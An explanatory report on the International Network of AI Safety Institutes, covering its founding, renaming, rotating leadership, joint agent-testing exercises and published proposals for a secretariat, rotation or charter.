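# Proposals to give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a secretariat or charter

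## What is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and who runs it now?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence. It has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no staff or budget of its own. One member organises the work for the others, and the United Kingdom has done so since December 2025. Researchers have proposed firmer arrangements, including a permanent staff, a common fund and formal membership rules.

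An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, whatever its current name. The UK government launched its institute around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and describes it as the world's first. Much of the work consists of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The network's members are different kinds of organisation. The EU's member is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that can also regulate AI companies. The American member is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Japan's institute involves 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technical organisations, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

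A secretariat is the staff who run an international body from day to day by arranging meetings, keeping records, following up projects and answering letters. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds managing the admission of members and drafting terms of reference. A host institution is an existing organisation that gives a secretariat its office space, payroll and legal status. Japan's institute has a roughly similar arrangement at home, with its secretariat inside the Innovation Platform Agency, an older government agency. A charter is a founding document, legally binding or not, that fixes a body's purpose, membership, decision rules and offices.

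### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for a network came out of the AI Seoul Summit, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, on 21 May 2024. They commended the institutes that some of them had created and listed steps that cooperation might include, such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and writing evaluations together. The network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition". The text has no date for it, no list of members and no description of its form.

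Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, but Kenya did not. By November, Kenya was listed as a member, while Germany and Italy took part only through the European Union, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) point out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary published by the think tank IAPS shortly before the launch. Neither founding text contains a criterion that explains the change.

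The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's launch on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members issued a Mission Statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the closest thing the Network has to a charter. The institutes and offices signed it themselves, whereas national leaders had signed in Seoul. The Network closely fits the definition of a transgovernmental network, a standing group of national agencies that cooperate directly, usually without a treaty.

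In the Mission Statement the members describe the Network as a forum for technical expertise and set out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, which may include joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same systems and compare results;
- shared approaches to interpreting tests;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

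The institutes promised little that anyone could hold them to, because each kept the right to decide how far it would take part. Each of the four areas is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list applies "in line with our mandates".

The Mission Statement does not mention a chair. In a fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), the US government announced that its own institute would be the "inaugural Chair". According to the fact sheet, the members would discuss governance, structure and the frequency of meetings in San Francisco. They had already agreed the Mission Statement by then, so it could hardly record the outcome. The Network's public statements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 do not report it either.

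### What the founding texts leave out

Neither the Seoul Statement nor the Mission Statement contains a provision on staff, budget, voting, admission or exit. In 2024 these were still open questions. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed leadership structures among the things members still had to consider. Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and concluded that the Network was better thought of as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself. They also saw an advantage in having so few rules, because members could still choose their structure freely.

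The Network had no staff, so the work fell to whoever was willing to do it. Adan and colleagues reported that the UK and US institutes performed the tasks of a secretariat, such as organising meetings, sharing advice and circulating information. The UK institute, which had the most resources, played a central role in supporting projects. The US Departments of State and Commerce helped with the San Francisco meeting. National governments paid for this work directly, and the Network needed no dedicated funds.

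The launch came with an announcement of more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text that AI systems generate). None of it went into a common fund for the Network to administer, and each government was to spend its share through its own agencies. NIST lists separate pledges from the United States, Australia and Korea, and from three private funders: the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, a non-profit supported by AI developers and philanthropists. The pledges total about $11.3 million with one year of Korea's money included, and well over $16 million with all four years that Korea promised.

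The network's lack of admission rules matters more now than it did in 2024. The American fact sheet called the ten "initial members", which suggests that the hosts expected more to join. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. The membership was still the same ten in July 2026. The founding texts don't say how a new institute can apply or how existing members should judge it, so members would find it equally hard to explain accepting or refusing one.

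The texts also have no provisions for a member leaving or its institute closing. This was a practical concern from the start because of the first chair, the US. On the day of the launch, SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, called the future of the US institute unclear. The institute rested on an executive order by President Biden that President-elect Donald Trump had pledged to repeal, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have given the institute a basis in law.

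### A vacant chair and a new name

Elizabeth Kelly, director of the American institute, resigned after the change of administration. By June 2025 the institute had different instructions and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a report in the Korean trade publication THE AI, states that the United States remained the Network's chair country after Kelly left, but the position of chair was vacant.

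The heads of the institutes raised the need for a new chair when they met at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 (the outlet THE AI misdates the summit to May). Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, said he was interested. The members chose him at a meeting in Vancouver in July, for a term beginning in November. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) also reported that the United Kingdom would take over the leadership from the United States after November. Both outlets had spoken to the head of the Korean institute, so their accounts are not fully independent.

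At the same meeting, members disagreed about the Network's name. According to THE AI, the United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and the United Kingdom wanted "Security", each matching the new name of its own institute. Japan, Singapore and Korea opposed any change, and the members postponed the question until December. Yoo confirms that the proposal failed because some members objected. This is the best public evidence of how the Network makes contested decisions. It has no voting rule, and objections from three of its ten members were apparently enough to stop both the outgoing leader and the incoming one.

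In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, and the network took a new name that contains none of the three disputed words. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) first reported the change on 8 December. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, followed a day later and does not explain how the objectors came to agree.

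The network's focus narrowed along with its name. In 2024 the members had written about understanding risks, reducing harm and helping countries at every stage of development. The UK government now described the network's purpose as building shared and internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, which it linked to public trust and the adoption of AI. The release contains no revised mission statement, so it is unclear whether the four areas of 2024 still apply.

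The leadership title also changed, from chair to "Network Coordinator". The press release assigns the role to the United Kingdom without naming a person. By then the UK institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. The role can more easily outlast a resignation if a country holds it, though the American experience shows that a country can still leave its post vacant.

### How the work gets done

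Public descriptions of the coordinator's job are short. In December the UK government wrote that the coordinator would help shape rigorous approaches to the scientific measurement of AI, and Beaumont spoke of supporting partners in developing practical ways of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, adds one concrete task: leading the work of turning shared lessons into detailed best-practice documents. None of these descriptions gives the coordinator authority over the agenda, money or who may join. The Network Coordinator is a member with extra duties, and its officials remain employees of the British government.

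Different members handle the Network's press questions and publications. Journalists were told to send questions to the US institute at the launch and to the British science ministry a year later. The Canadian government publishes the Mission Statement on its website, Singapore's institute hosts the guidance document, and the UK institute posts the Network's news. Members also abbreviate the Network's name differently. The UK institute writes NAAIMES, the Canadian government writes AAIMES Network, and the Japanese slides use NAAIMIES.

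Since the launch, members have held their general meetings alongside larger events that many of the officials, researchers and companies they want to meet already attend.

| Date | Place | Alongside | Public result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Separate launch meeting | Mission Statement; United States as chair |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Heads of institutes discuss the vacant chair |
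| July 2025 | Vancouver | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | United Kingdom chosen to lead; renaming put off |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS, an AI research conference | New name; United Kingdom as Network Coordinator |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Planned meeting to compare lessons and agree priorities |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First best-practice guidance |

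Between these gatherings, the members hold technical workshops, bilateral meetings and directors' meetings, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. They also divide the writing among themselves. The February post listed eight areas of consensus and five open questions. Participants agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, report enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. They could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

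Individual institutes then addressed some of the open questions in their own posts. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, and France's wrote about what to prioritize when money and time are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution, published by its industry ministry (ISED), lists the EU AI Office as a fourth author in the series.

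The two countries that have led the Network describe its common work in noticeably different terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American announcement of the same February text, describes CAISI as the Network's founder and notes that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. It lists the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and it ends with a promise to keep advocating for US interests.

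In July 2026, seven months after San Diego, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the more detailed document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models they did not build. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and explains how to choose an objective, select existing tests, and run and debug them. Much of it builds on a NIST draft.

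The guide does not cover the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks, or evaluations of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) puts agents first in the next round of work.

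Governments in the Network also do much of their cooperating outside it. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reports that the two countries' institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety in July 2026. The US and UK also deal directly with each other over access to the newest American models. The Telegraph, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to stop sharing models with the UK institute, and had restored the access by mid-October. This account comes from a summary in *Ukraine’s drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026), a news digest from the Australian think tank ASPI. If it is right, the US, the Network's founding chair, cut off the UK, its current coordinator, from the systems the UK most needs to test, and no Network rule prevented this.

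### Who coordinates in 2027?

The UK AI Security Institute describes its role as "Network Coordinator in 2026". The founding texts don't set a term of office or a way to choose a successor, so the phrase could mean a fixed one-year term or just the year in which the institute was writing. The institute's July 2026 statement includes plans for further guidance but doesn't name a coordinator for 2027. As of late October 2026, no member has publicly named one or said that the United Kingdom will continue.

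A December announcement about the Network's leadership would fit the earlier pattern. According to NeurIPS's *Australasian AI Research Gatherings* (2026), the conference meets in Sydney from 6 to 12 December. Australia belongs to the Network, although the members have not announced a meeting there. They may already have chosen a leader, since in 2025 they settled on British leadership in July and the official announcement came five months later.

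## What would a secretariat do, and who has proposed one?

The most detailed proposals for a secretariat date from the weeks before the San Francisco meeting of November 2024, when the members had not yet decided how the Network would run. Three research organisations published advice for the members. Two recommended a secretariat, while the third recommended that the members first finish a few projects together and did not propose any permanent staff.

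### Three papers for San Francisco

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote *Weaving a Safety Net*, a review of what governments had promised and how their institutes already worked together. Its summary of the review, *Safer together*, appeared on the OECD's AI policy site on 18 November 2024. The Future Society recommended a central body to coordinate the Network and urged members to use the San Francisco meeting to define the Network's scope, set terms for membership and pick practical projects. It compared a secretariat that moves between members with one that stays in a single country or sits inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD, but did not choose between them. The summary warns that hosting by an organisation such as the OECD could bring slow procedures and less attention to the most advanced AI.

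In their commentary for IAPS, Adan and colleagues asked what the Network should work on, what structure it should have and how it should promote cooperation. They recommended tiers of membership, working groups, joint funding and a small secretariat. They also mentioned the OECD and the UN as possible hosts but credited that idea to a forthcoming paper by The Future Society, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for it.

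The third paper, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for CSIS, appeared within the month before the meeting. They put nine questions to the members and gave a recommendation for each. Their main advice was to do a few specific projects well, because the institutes did not have the staff or money to cooperate on everything. They suggested starting with a shared research agenda and meeting about every six months. Members that contributed more time, money and expertise would earn a greater say, which Allen and Adamson expected to favour the United States and the United Kingdom.

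Microsoft funded the CSIS paper, according to a note at its end. In October 2024, Microsoft had signed a letter asking Congress to give the American institute a basis in law, and Allen and Adamson cite that letter in their case for the institutes. They argue that the United States should lead the Network because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. The paper supports some of what Microsoft wanted, but this does not show that Microsoft shaped its advice.

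### Eleven jobs

*Safer together* contains the longest published list of what a secretariat for the Network could do. The list's eleven items are in no particular order and range from booking rooms to standardising how institutes test AI. The table sorts them into clerical, coordinating and technical work and adds who does each job now, as far as the members' public statements show.

| Job | Kind of work | Who does it now |
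| --- | --- | --- |
| Organising meetings and events | Clerical | Mostly the member that hosts |
| Facilitating working groups | Coordination | Whichever members lead a project |
| Managing the admission of members | Coordination | Nobody, as far as is public |
| Drafting terms of reference | Coordination | Nobody, as far as is public, since the Mission Statement of 2024 |
| Securing funds | Coordination | Each government, for its own work |
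| Representing the Network internationally | Coordination | Mainly the United Kingdom, without a published mandate |
| Connecting research with policy | Coordination | Each institute, with its own government |
| Aligning research agendas | Technical | Members that volunteer, such as Australia and Canada |
| Standardising evaluations | Technical | The United Kingdom leads, with much of the text from a NIST draft |
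| Coordinating joint research | Technical | Members that volunteer, such as Singapore |
| Sharing technical expertise | Technical | All the institutes, at workshops and in their own posts |

The Network can meet and publish without a secretariat, and its members already manage the clerical work fairly well. They have held or planned six general meetings in the 20 months since the launch, more than the two a year that Allen and Adamson suggested. They also kept working while the post of chair was vacant. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), the Network released two papers for its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver: a research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content, led by Australia and Canada, and the findings of a joint testing exercise.

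However, the institutes have few staff to do this work. CSIS reported in 2024 that the more established ones employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. Assigning two people to run the Network's affairs would take up 7 to 10 per cent of the staff at an institute of that size. Adan and colleagues similarly argued that a secretariat would relieve the institutes that were informally keeping joint projects going, and would help those projects continue from year to year.

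The clearest gaps are in coordination, where nobody visibly handles admission or terms of reference. A secretariat could fill only part of these gaps. It could receive an application from Brazil or Germany, check it against criteria and prepare a recommendation, but the members would first have to agree on those criteria. If they have avoided setting them because they disagree, extra staff will not resolve the disagreement.

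The technical jobs are the hardest to judge from a list, because "standardising evaluations" could mean circulating a document that describes tests or designing the tests themselves. The Network's joint testing exercises show the work in more detail.

### The third joint testing exercise

The members had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025, the first in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, which covered how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered agents, and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, describes it as the largest so far. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the institutes divided the work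 and lists 70 contributors.

The participants were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking particular models. Singapore's institute led one strand of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the other, on cybersecurity. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the cybersecurity strand used software that the American centre had written. A secretariat could have arranged the calls, kept the timetable and recorded who had agreed to do what, but it could not have made the United States join, because each member decides how far to take part.

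For the first strand, the participants tested two models as agents, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers it learned in training. Two more models graded the agents' behaviour. The institutes did not publish the models' names. Most of the tasks came from existing public tests, and the participants rewrote some that other researchers had designed for chatbots. For example, a request for instructions on doing something harmful became a request to do it. France contributed one set of tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The agents received simulated tools, so they could appear to read a file or send money without doing so. A secretariat could have kept an inventory of available tests, but deciding whether a task measures fraud, and rebuilding it so that an agent can attempt it, requires people who design tests.

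The participants translated 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In most countries, native speakers checked a machine translation. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks because they were computer code, and the institutes had to discuss which parts programmers in each country would write in their own language. Some errors remained. For example, a name might be changed in a task but not in the tool that the task relied on, and the tool would then fail. A coordinator with some programming knowledge could reduce such errors by keeping one master copy and checking each change against it, but the translations would still depend on the institutes' speakers of each language.

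A secretariat could run the network's tests centrally only if it employed engineers and paid for computing, and it would then be a small testing laboratory. In the first strand, Singapore's institute ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own testing software, and sent the others the results with detailed grading guides and a calculator that scored every language the same way. France tried a different model and different instructions for the judges, and Korea varied the models' settings and size. In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia each tested two open models on 119 hacking and programming tasks from two public test sets. All three began with identical settings, then each changed something different, such as the amount of text the agent could process or the tools it could use.

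The institutes graded the agents' behaviour by hand, each in one to three languages, while Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades for English. Graders did not always agree about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent could safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some insisted on a pass or a fail and others marked the case as impossible to assess. The two judge models could not replace human graders. Depending on the language, one gave different grades from the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. A secretariat could help the institutes compare results by collecting disputed cases and circulating the agreed answers before the next round, and Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases early. But the grading itself required people who knew both the language and the subject.

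**Publishing.** Several members announced the results on their own websites in July 2025. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), focuses on the EU's part in the cybersecurity strand. Singapore's institute released the full report later that year as *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*.

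These accounts differ on both the results and who led the exercise. UK AISI wrote in its summary that model F became less accurate as testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and that model E hardly changed. Seah and colleagues report the reverse in the full report. Both sources name Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders, but the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. The errors are minor, but the exercise was meant to show evaluators which settings matter, and if the full report is right, a reader of the British summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models. One editor responsible for every version would probably have caught this, and that would not require a large office.

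A secretariat could also preserve lessons from one exercise to the next. Participants in the third round improved on the second, for example, by using two judge models instead of one and by keeping the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so that the human graders would not copy them. These lessons carried over easily because Singapore and the United Kingdom helped to lead both rounds. If a different pair of institutes led the next one, or if key people left, the lessons would survive only in the published reports and in whatever files the institutes chose to pass on.

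### Why start small?

Adan and colleagues thought the members should formalise the Network's coordination, but modestly. Their proposed secretariat would mainly help the institutes cooperate on technical matters, much as the British and American institutes were already doing. Countries with the most developed institutes would hold its few permanent positions, and in 2024 that probably meant the United Kingdom and the United States. One to three other core members would join them for limited periods. Countries with lesser forms of membership could give their views but would not run it.

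They argued that a small office would add capacity and give outside organisations a point of contact without centralising the Network too much. It would also leave members free to change the arrangement as more countries built strong institutes. The secretariat could still expand later, since those of other international organisations had started small and grown. They wanted to avoid an "independent power center" in the Network's early stages. In their view, the Network was valuable as a place where technical agencies worked together, and the secretariat existed to serve that work.

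The same paper contains a more practical argument against a large technical office. Companies had been giving the British and American institutes access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advised against extending this access to the whole Network, because the information was sensitive, some members had weaker cybersecurity and the Network could not make companies comply. They thought the companies cooperated with the two governments partly because the companies were located in those countries. A central office that wanted to test the newest models would face the same obstacles. The third exercise avoided them by using mostly public tests and studying methods, so it doesn't show that the members could pool their more sensitive work.

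The argument that secretariats tend to grow could also put governments off, since any that dislike a powerful office would have a reason to oppose even the first two posts. The plan would have tied the secretariat to the countries that held its permanent positions, because the people in them would represent their governments. That would have made it more like a small steering committee than a staff working for all ten members. The changes at the American institute in 2025 could then have disrupted the secretariat too, when the Network most needed continuity.

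The members chose an even smaller arrangement, in which one country coordinates with no permanent partner and no published rotation. This arrangement has produced the best-practice guide of July 2026, so it can support a modest programme. Nobody has published how much of the British institute's staff time it takes, so it is difficult to say how much a secretariat would save.

### Proposals since the launch

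Few people have published proposals for the Network's organisation since 2024. No plan for a secretariat from 2025 or 2026 is as detailed as those written before the San Francisco meeting, and no member appears to have publicly asked for a secretariat. The later proposals mostly concern the Network's technical work, its links to other bodies or creating something new.

Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) reviewed what the institutes and their partners were doing in *Assuring AI in 2025*, written for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Their recommendations on validating generative AI models and governing the data involved fall under the technical jobs on The Future Society's list.

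Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, comes closer in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She called the Network one of the most tangible achievements of the AI summits and wanted governments to strengthen the institutions that already evaluate AI. She specifically suggested linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that published its first assessment in July 2026. Someone would have to maintain that link by agreeing on what the institutes could share and answering the panel's questions. The Future Society lists this as a job for the secretariat, but at present it would fall to the British coordinator or whichever institute volunteered.

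According to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October 2026 for a new international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The news report does not mention the Network, although monitoring harms and incidents was among the possible tasks its founders listed in Seoul. A registry needs staff every day to receive and check reports and protect confidential details. The Network's institutes currently volunteer for projects and meet every few months. Under this arrangement, they could help define what counts as an incident but would struggle to run the registry.

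## Should the secretariat rotate among members or stay in one country?

If the members ran a secretariat themselves, they would have to decide whether one country should always staff it or members should take turns. The Future Society gave arguments for and against each arrangement in *Safer together*, and Adan and colleagues proposed combining the two.

### Taking turns or staying put

The Future Society's example of a rotating secretariat is the G7, a group of wealthy democracies whose presidency changes every year. Taking turns spreads the administrative work and stops one member from dominating the agenda for long. Each host also brings its own specialities, which could widen the Network's expertise. But a new host can change the priorities, so the Network may drift from its purpose. The Network also loses some knowledge of the previous team's work at each handover, which slows long projects.

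A fixed secretariat lets the same people plan several years ahead and keep the contacts they have made. The Future Society's main worry about this arrangement is that other members would suspect the host of setting priorities to suit itself, and that some regions might then hold back from taking part.

The World Bank is a poor guide to how much suspicion a secretariat inside the British or American institute would face. The Bank has its headquarters in Washington, but its staff work for an international organisation, not the US government. Staff inside either institute would be civil servants under a minister. Other members would probably care more about who employs the staff than about where they work.

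Rotation has practical problems too. With ten members and one-year terms, each country would wait nine years between turns, and by then few of the people who had learned the job would still be there. Some members would also find a turn harder to manage than others. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists every member except Kenya as attending the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. It doesn't explain the absence, but a member that has trouble sending a director to a meeting would have more trouble running the secretariat for a year. The members could let small institutes skip their turn, but that would weaken the main reason to rotate, which is to share influence evenly.

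### The IAPS mixture

The IAPS plan would combine permanent members, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, with one to three rotating members. Only core members, meaning countries with an established institute or an equivalent body, could hold the rotating positions.

The number of rotating positions would affect both the permanent countries' share of the secretariat and how often other countries serve. With one rotating position, the two permanent countries would supply two of the three representatives. With two they would supply half, and with three they would be a minority. Their share would matter even though Adan and colleagues proposed no voting rule for the secretariat, because the people who draft agendas and documents influence what the members decide. If all eight remaining members qualified and terms lasted a year, each would serve once every eight years with one rotating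 position and about once every three years with three.

Combining two permanent members with rotating ones keeps some experienced people in place at every handover, which simple rotation does not. It also lets the other members see how the secretariat works, so they have less reason to distrust the permanent pair. Adan and colleagues expected the secretariat to rotate more as other countries built strong institutes. They did not say how a country would lose a permanent position, and the two holders would have had little reason to give theirs up.

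They also mentioned simpler designs for later, including full rotation and a secretariat housed in one institute. The British institute was a candidate because it had the most resources, and the American one because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

### How other bodies run by their members manage

The G7 has no permanent staff. The government that holds the presidency organises the year's meetings, proposes priorities and coordinates the drafting of joint statements. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who works with the others whichever country presides. Records are scattered because each presidency usually builds its own website. A research group at the University of Toronto keeps the best-known public archive.

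A G7 project can outlast the presidency that started it when someone besides the host maintains it. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, during its 2023 presidency. Italy continued it in 2024, and the OECD, which has permanent staff, became responsible for collecting companies' reports on how they apply the code.

Rotation can also give the job to a country that the others no longer trust. Russia was due to host the G8 summit in Sochi in 2014, but after it annexed Crimea, the other seven members refused to go and met as the G7 in Brussels instead.

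The International Medical Device Regulators Forum resembles the Network more closely, because its members are public agencies that write technical guidance together and cannot bind one another. Its chair changes every year, and the country or region that holds the chair also provides the secretariat. One of its main projects was on software that works as a medical device, such as a program that helps diagnose disease from a scan. The project's working group published definitions in 2013, a way of sorting such software by risk in 2014, and guidance on quality management in 2015 and clinical evaluation in 2017. Meanwhile, the chair passed from the European Union to the United States, Japan, Brazil and Canada. The US Food and Drug Administration led the group throughout, so the project did not depend on what each new secretariat knew.

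China chaired the forum in 2018 and Russia in 2019. Equal turns therefore make each decision to admit a member more consequential. If the Network admitted China as a full member under a simple rotation, Chinese officials would eventually run its secretariat, and the United States would probably object long before then. The IAPS plan avoids this problem by suggesting that China could be an associate member, which carries no position in the secretariat.

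The International Competition Network, which links the agencies that enforce competition law, has kept its secretariat in one country while changing its leadership. Canada's Competition Bureau has long housed the secretariat, and the heads of the German, British and Mexican agencies, among others, have chaired the steering group. A different member hosts the annual conference each year, and groups of agencies write recommended practices on subjects such as merger review. These practices, like the AI network's guidance, are not binding.

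| Body | Who does the secretariat's work | For how long | What carries projects over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 | The government holding the presidency | One year | Sherpas, and outside bodies with staff |
| Medical device forum | The member holding the chair | One year | Working groups that keep their leaders |
| International Competition Network | Canada's Competition Bureau | No regular rotation | A standing office and working groups |
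| The Network | Whichever members volunteer, with one country coordinating | No published term | The institutes that lead each project |

These bodies have an easier task than the Network in one respect, because competition agencies and medical regulators have legal powers over the companies they deal with at home. Most of the Network's institutes have no such powers over AI developers, and the most advanced developers are concentrated in one member country.

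### Two leaders in two years

The Network's history supports some of The Future Society's worries about both models. The United States changed its policy on AI safety within months of becoming the first chair, and a permanent secretariat inside the American institute would have gone through the same change. The shift continued in May 2026, when NIST, the institute's parent agency, also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The consortium's new work includes promoting American AI technology, although one of its six task groups still covers chemical and biological security. Secretariat staff employed by NIST would have found it hard to persuade the other nine members that they were neutral.

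Joint projects suffered little when the chair was vacant in 2025 because the institutes responsible for each project kept it going, as in the medical device forum. The work that stalled needed a decision from all the members, such as choosing a new chair, and a secretariat could have put that decision on an agenda sooner.

Keeping the coordinating role in one country doesn't keep the same people in charge of it. By September 2026 the British institute had its third head in about 14 months, Henry de Zoete, although Britain was still the network's coordinator.

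The Network's purpose also narrowed during this period, even though the Network had neither a permanent secretariat nor a regular rotation. The governments of both leading countries had changed what they wanted from their institutes. A secretariat of any design would have had trouble holding members to the aims of 2024 once two of the most influential had moved away from them.

### Britain loses early access

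The United Kingdom's vulnerability as coordinator became public in September 2026. The British institute is best known for testing models before their release, but it has no legal power to make companies provide them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received access. His institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

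On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Reuters relayed the story the same day (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. Politico's sources were unnamed, but a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Reuters described a request, while ASPI's later summary of the Telegraph's reporting mentions an order, though the difference may be small for companies that need the US government's goodwill.

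The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that developers may again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the White House nor the companies had commented. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

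*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the restriction may have begun earlier.

The episode appears to have had little direct effect on the Network. Its members share methods and mostly test models that anyone can obtain, and there is no public sign that a meeting or document was delayed. The indirect effects could be larger. The members plan to write guidance on testing AI agents next, and a coordinator that cannot examine the newest agents has less relevant experience. Britain also needed a favour from the United States while coordinating a group that includes it. A government in that position might hesitate to press the Americans to join the next testing exercise, or to oppose them over a document. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a secretariat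 should not give members reason to suspect it.

The Future Society warned in 2024 that institutes could come to rely too heavily on one another and that diplomatic tension might then end their cooperation. The warning was about institutes that specialise in particular kinds of testing, but it also applies to a Network that relies on one country to coordinate it. The IAPS mix of permanent and rotating members would not have removed the problem, because the dispute was between the two countries most likely to hold the permanent positions. It would have helped only if the rotating members could have kept the office running during the dispute.

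Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think Britain is well placed to be an honest broker, since its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made a similar case. They have a point, because no other member could have guaranteed access to American models either. But a country whose institute depends less on early access to those models would have less to lose in a quarrel with Washington, and might be freer to treat all members alike.

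### Dividing the job

The choice between a rotating and a fixed secretariat is easier if members separate its tasks. Keeping records, maintaining the master copies of tests and answering letters all benefit from staying in one place. These tasks give the host little influence over the Network, so other members have less reason to be suspicious. Setting the agenda and speaking for the Network carry more influence and could rotate. Institutes that volunteer to lead technical projects could keep them until each project ends.

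This is roughly how the International Competition Network works. In the AI safety network, a member other than the United States or the United Kingdom should probably host the records office. Canada and Singapore are plausible candidates, since the Canadian government already publishes the Mission Statement and Singapore's institute hosts the first best-practice guide. Either government could lose interest or change its policy, so the members would need complete copies of the records elsewhere. Two or three people could staff the office.

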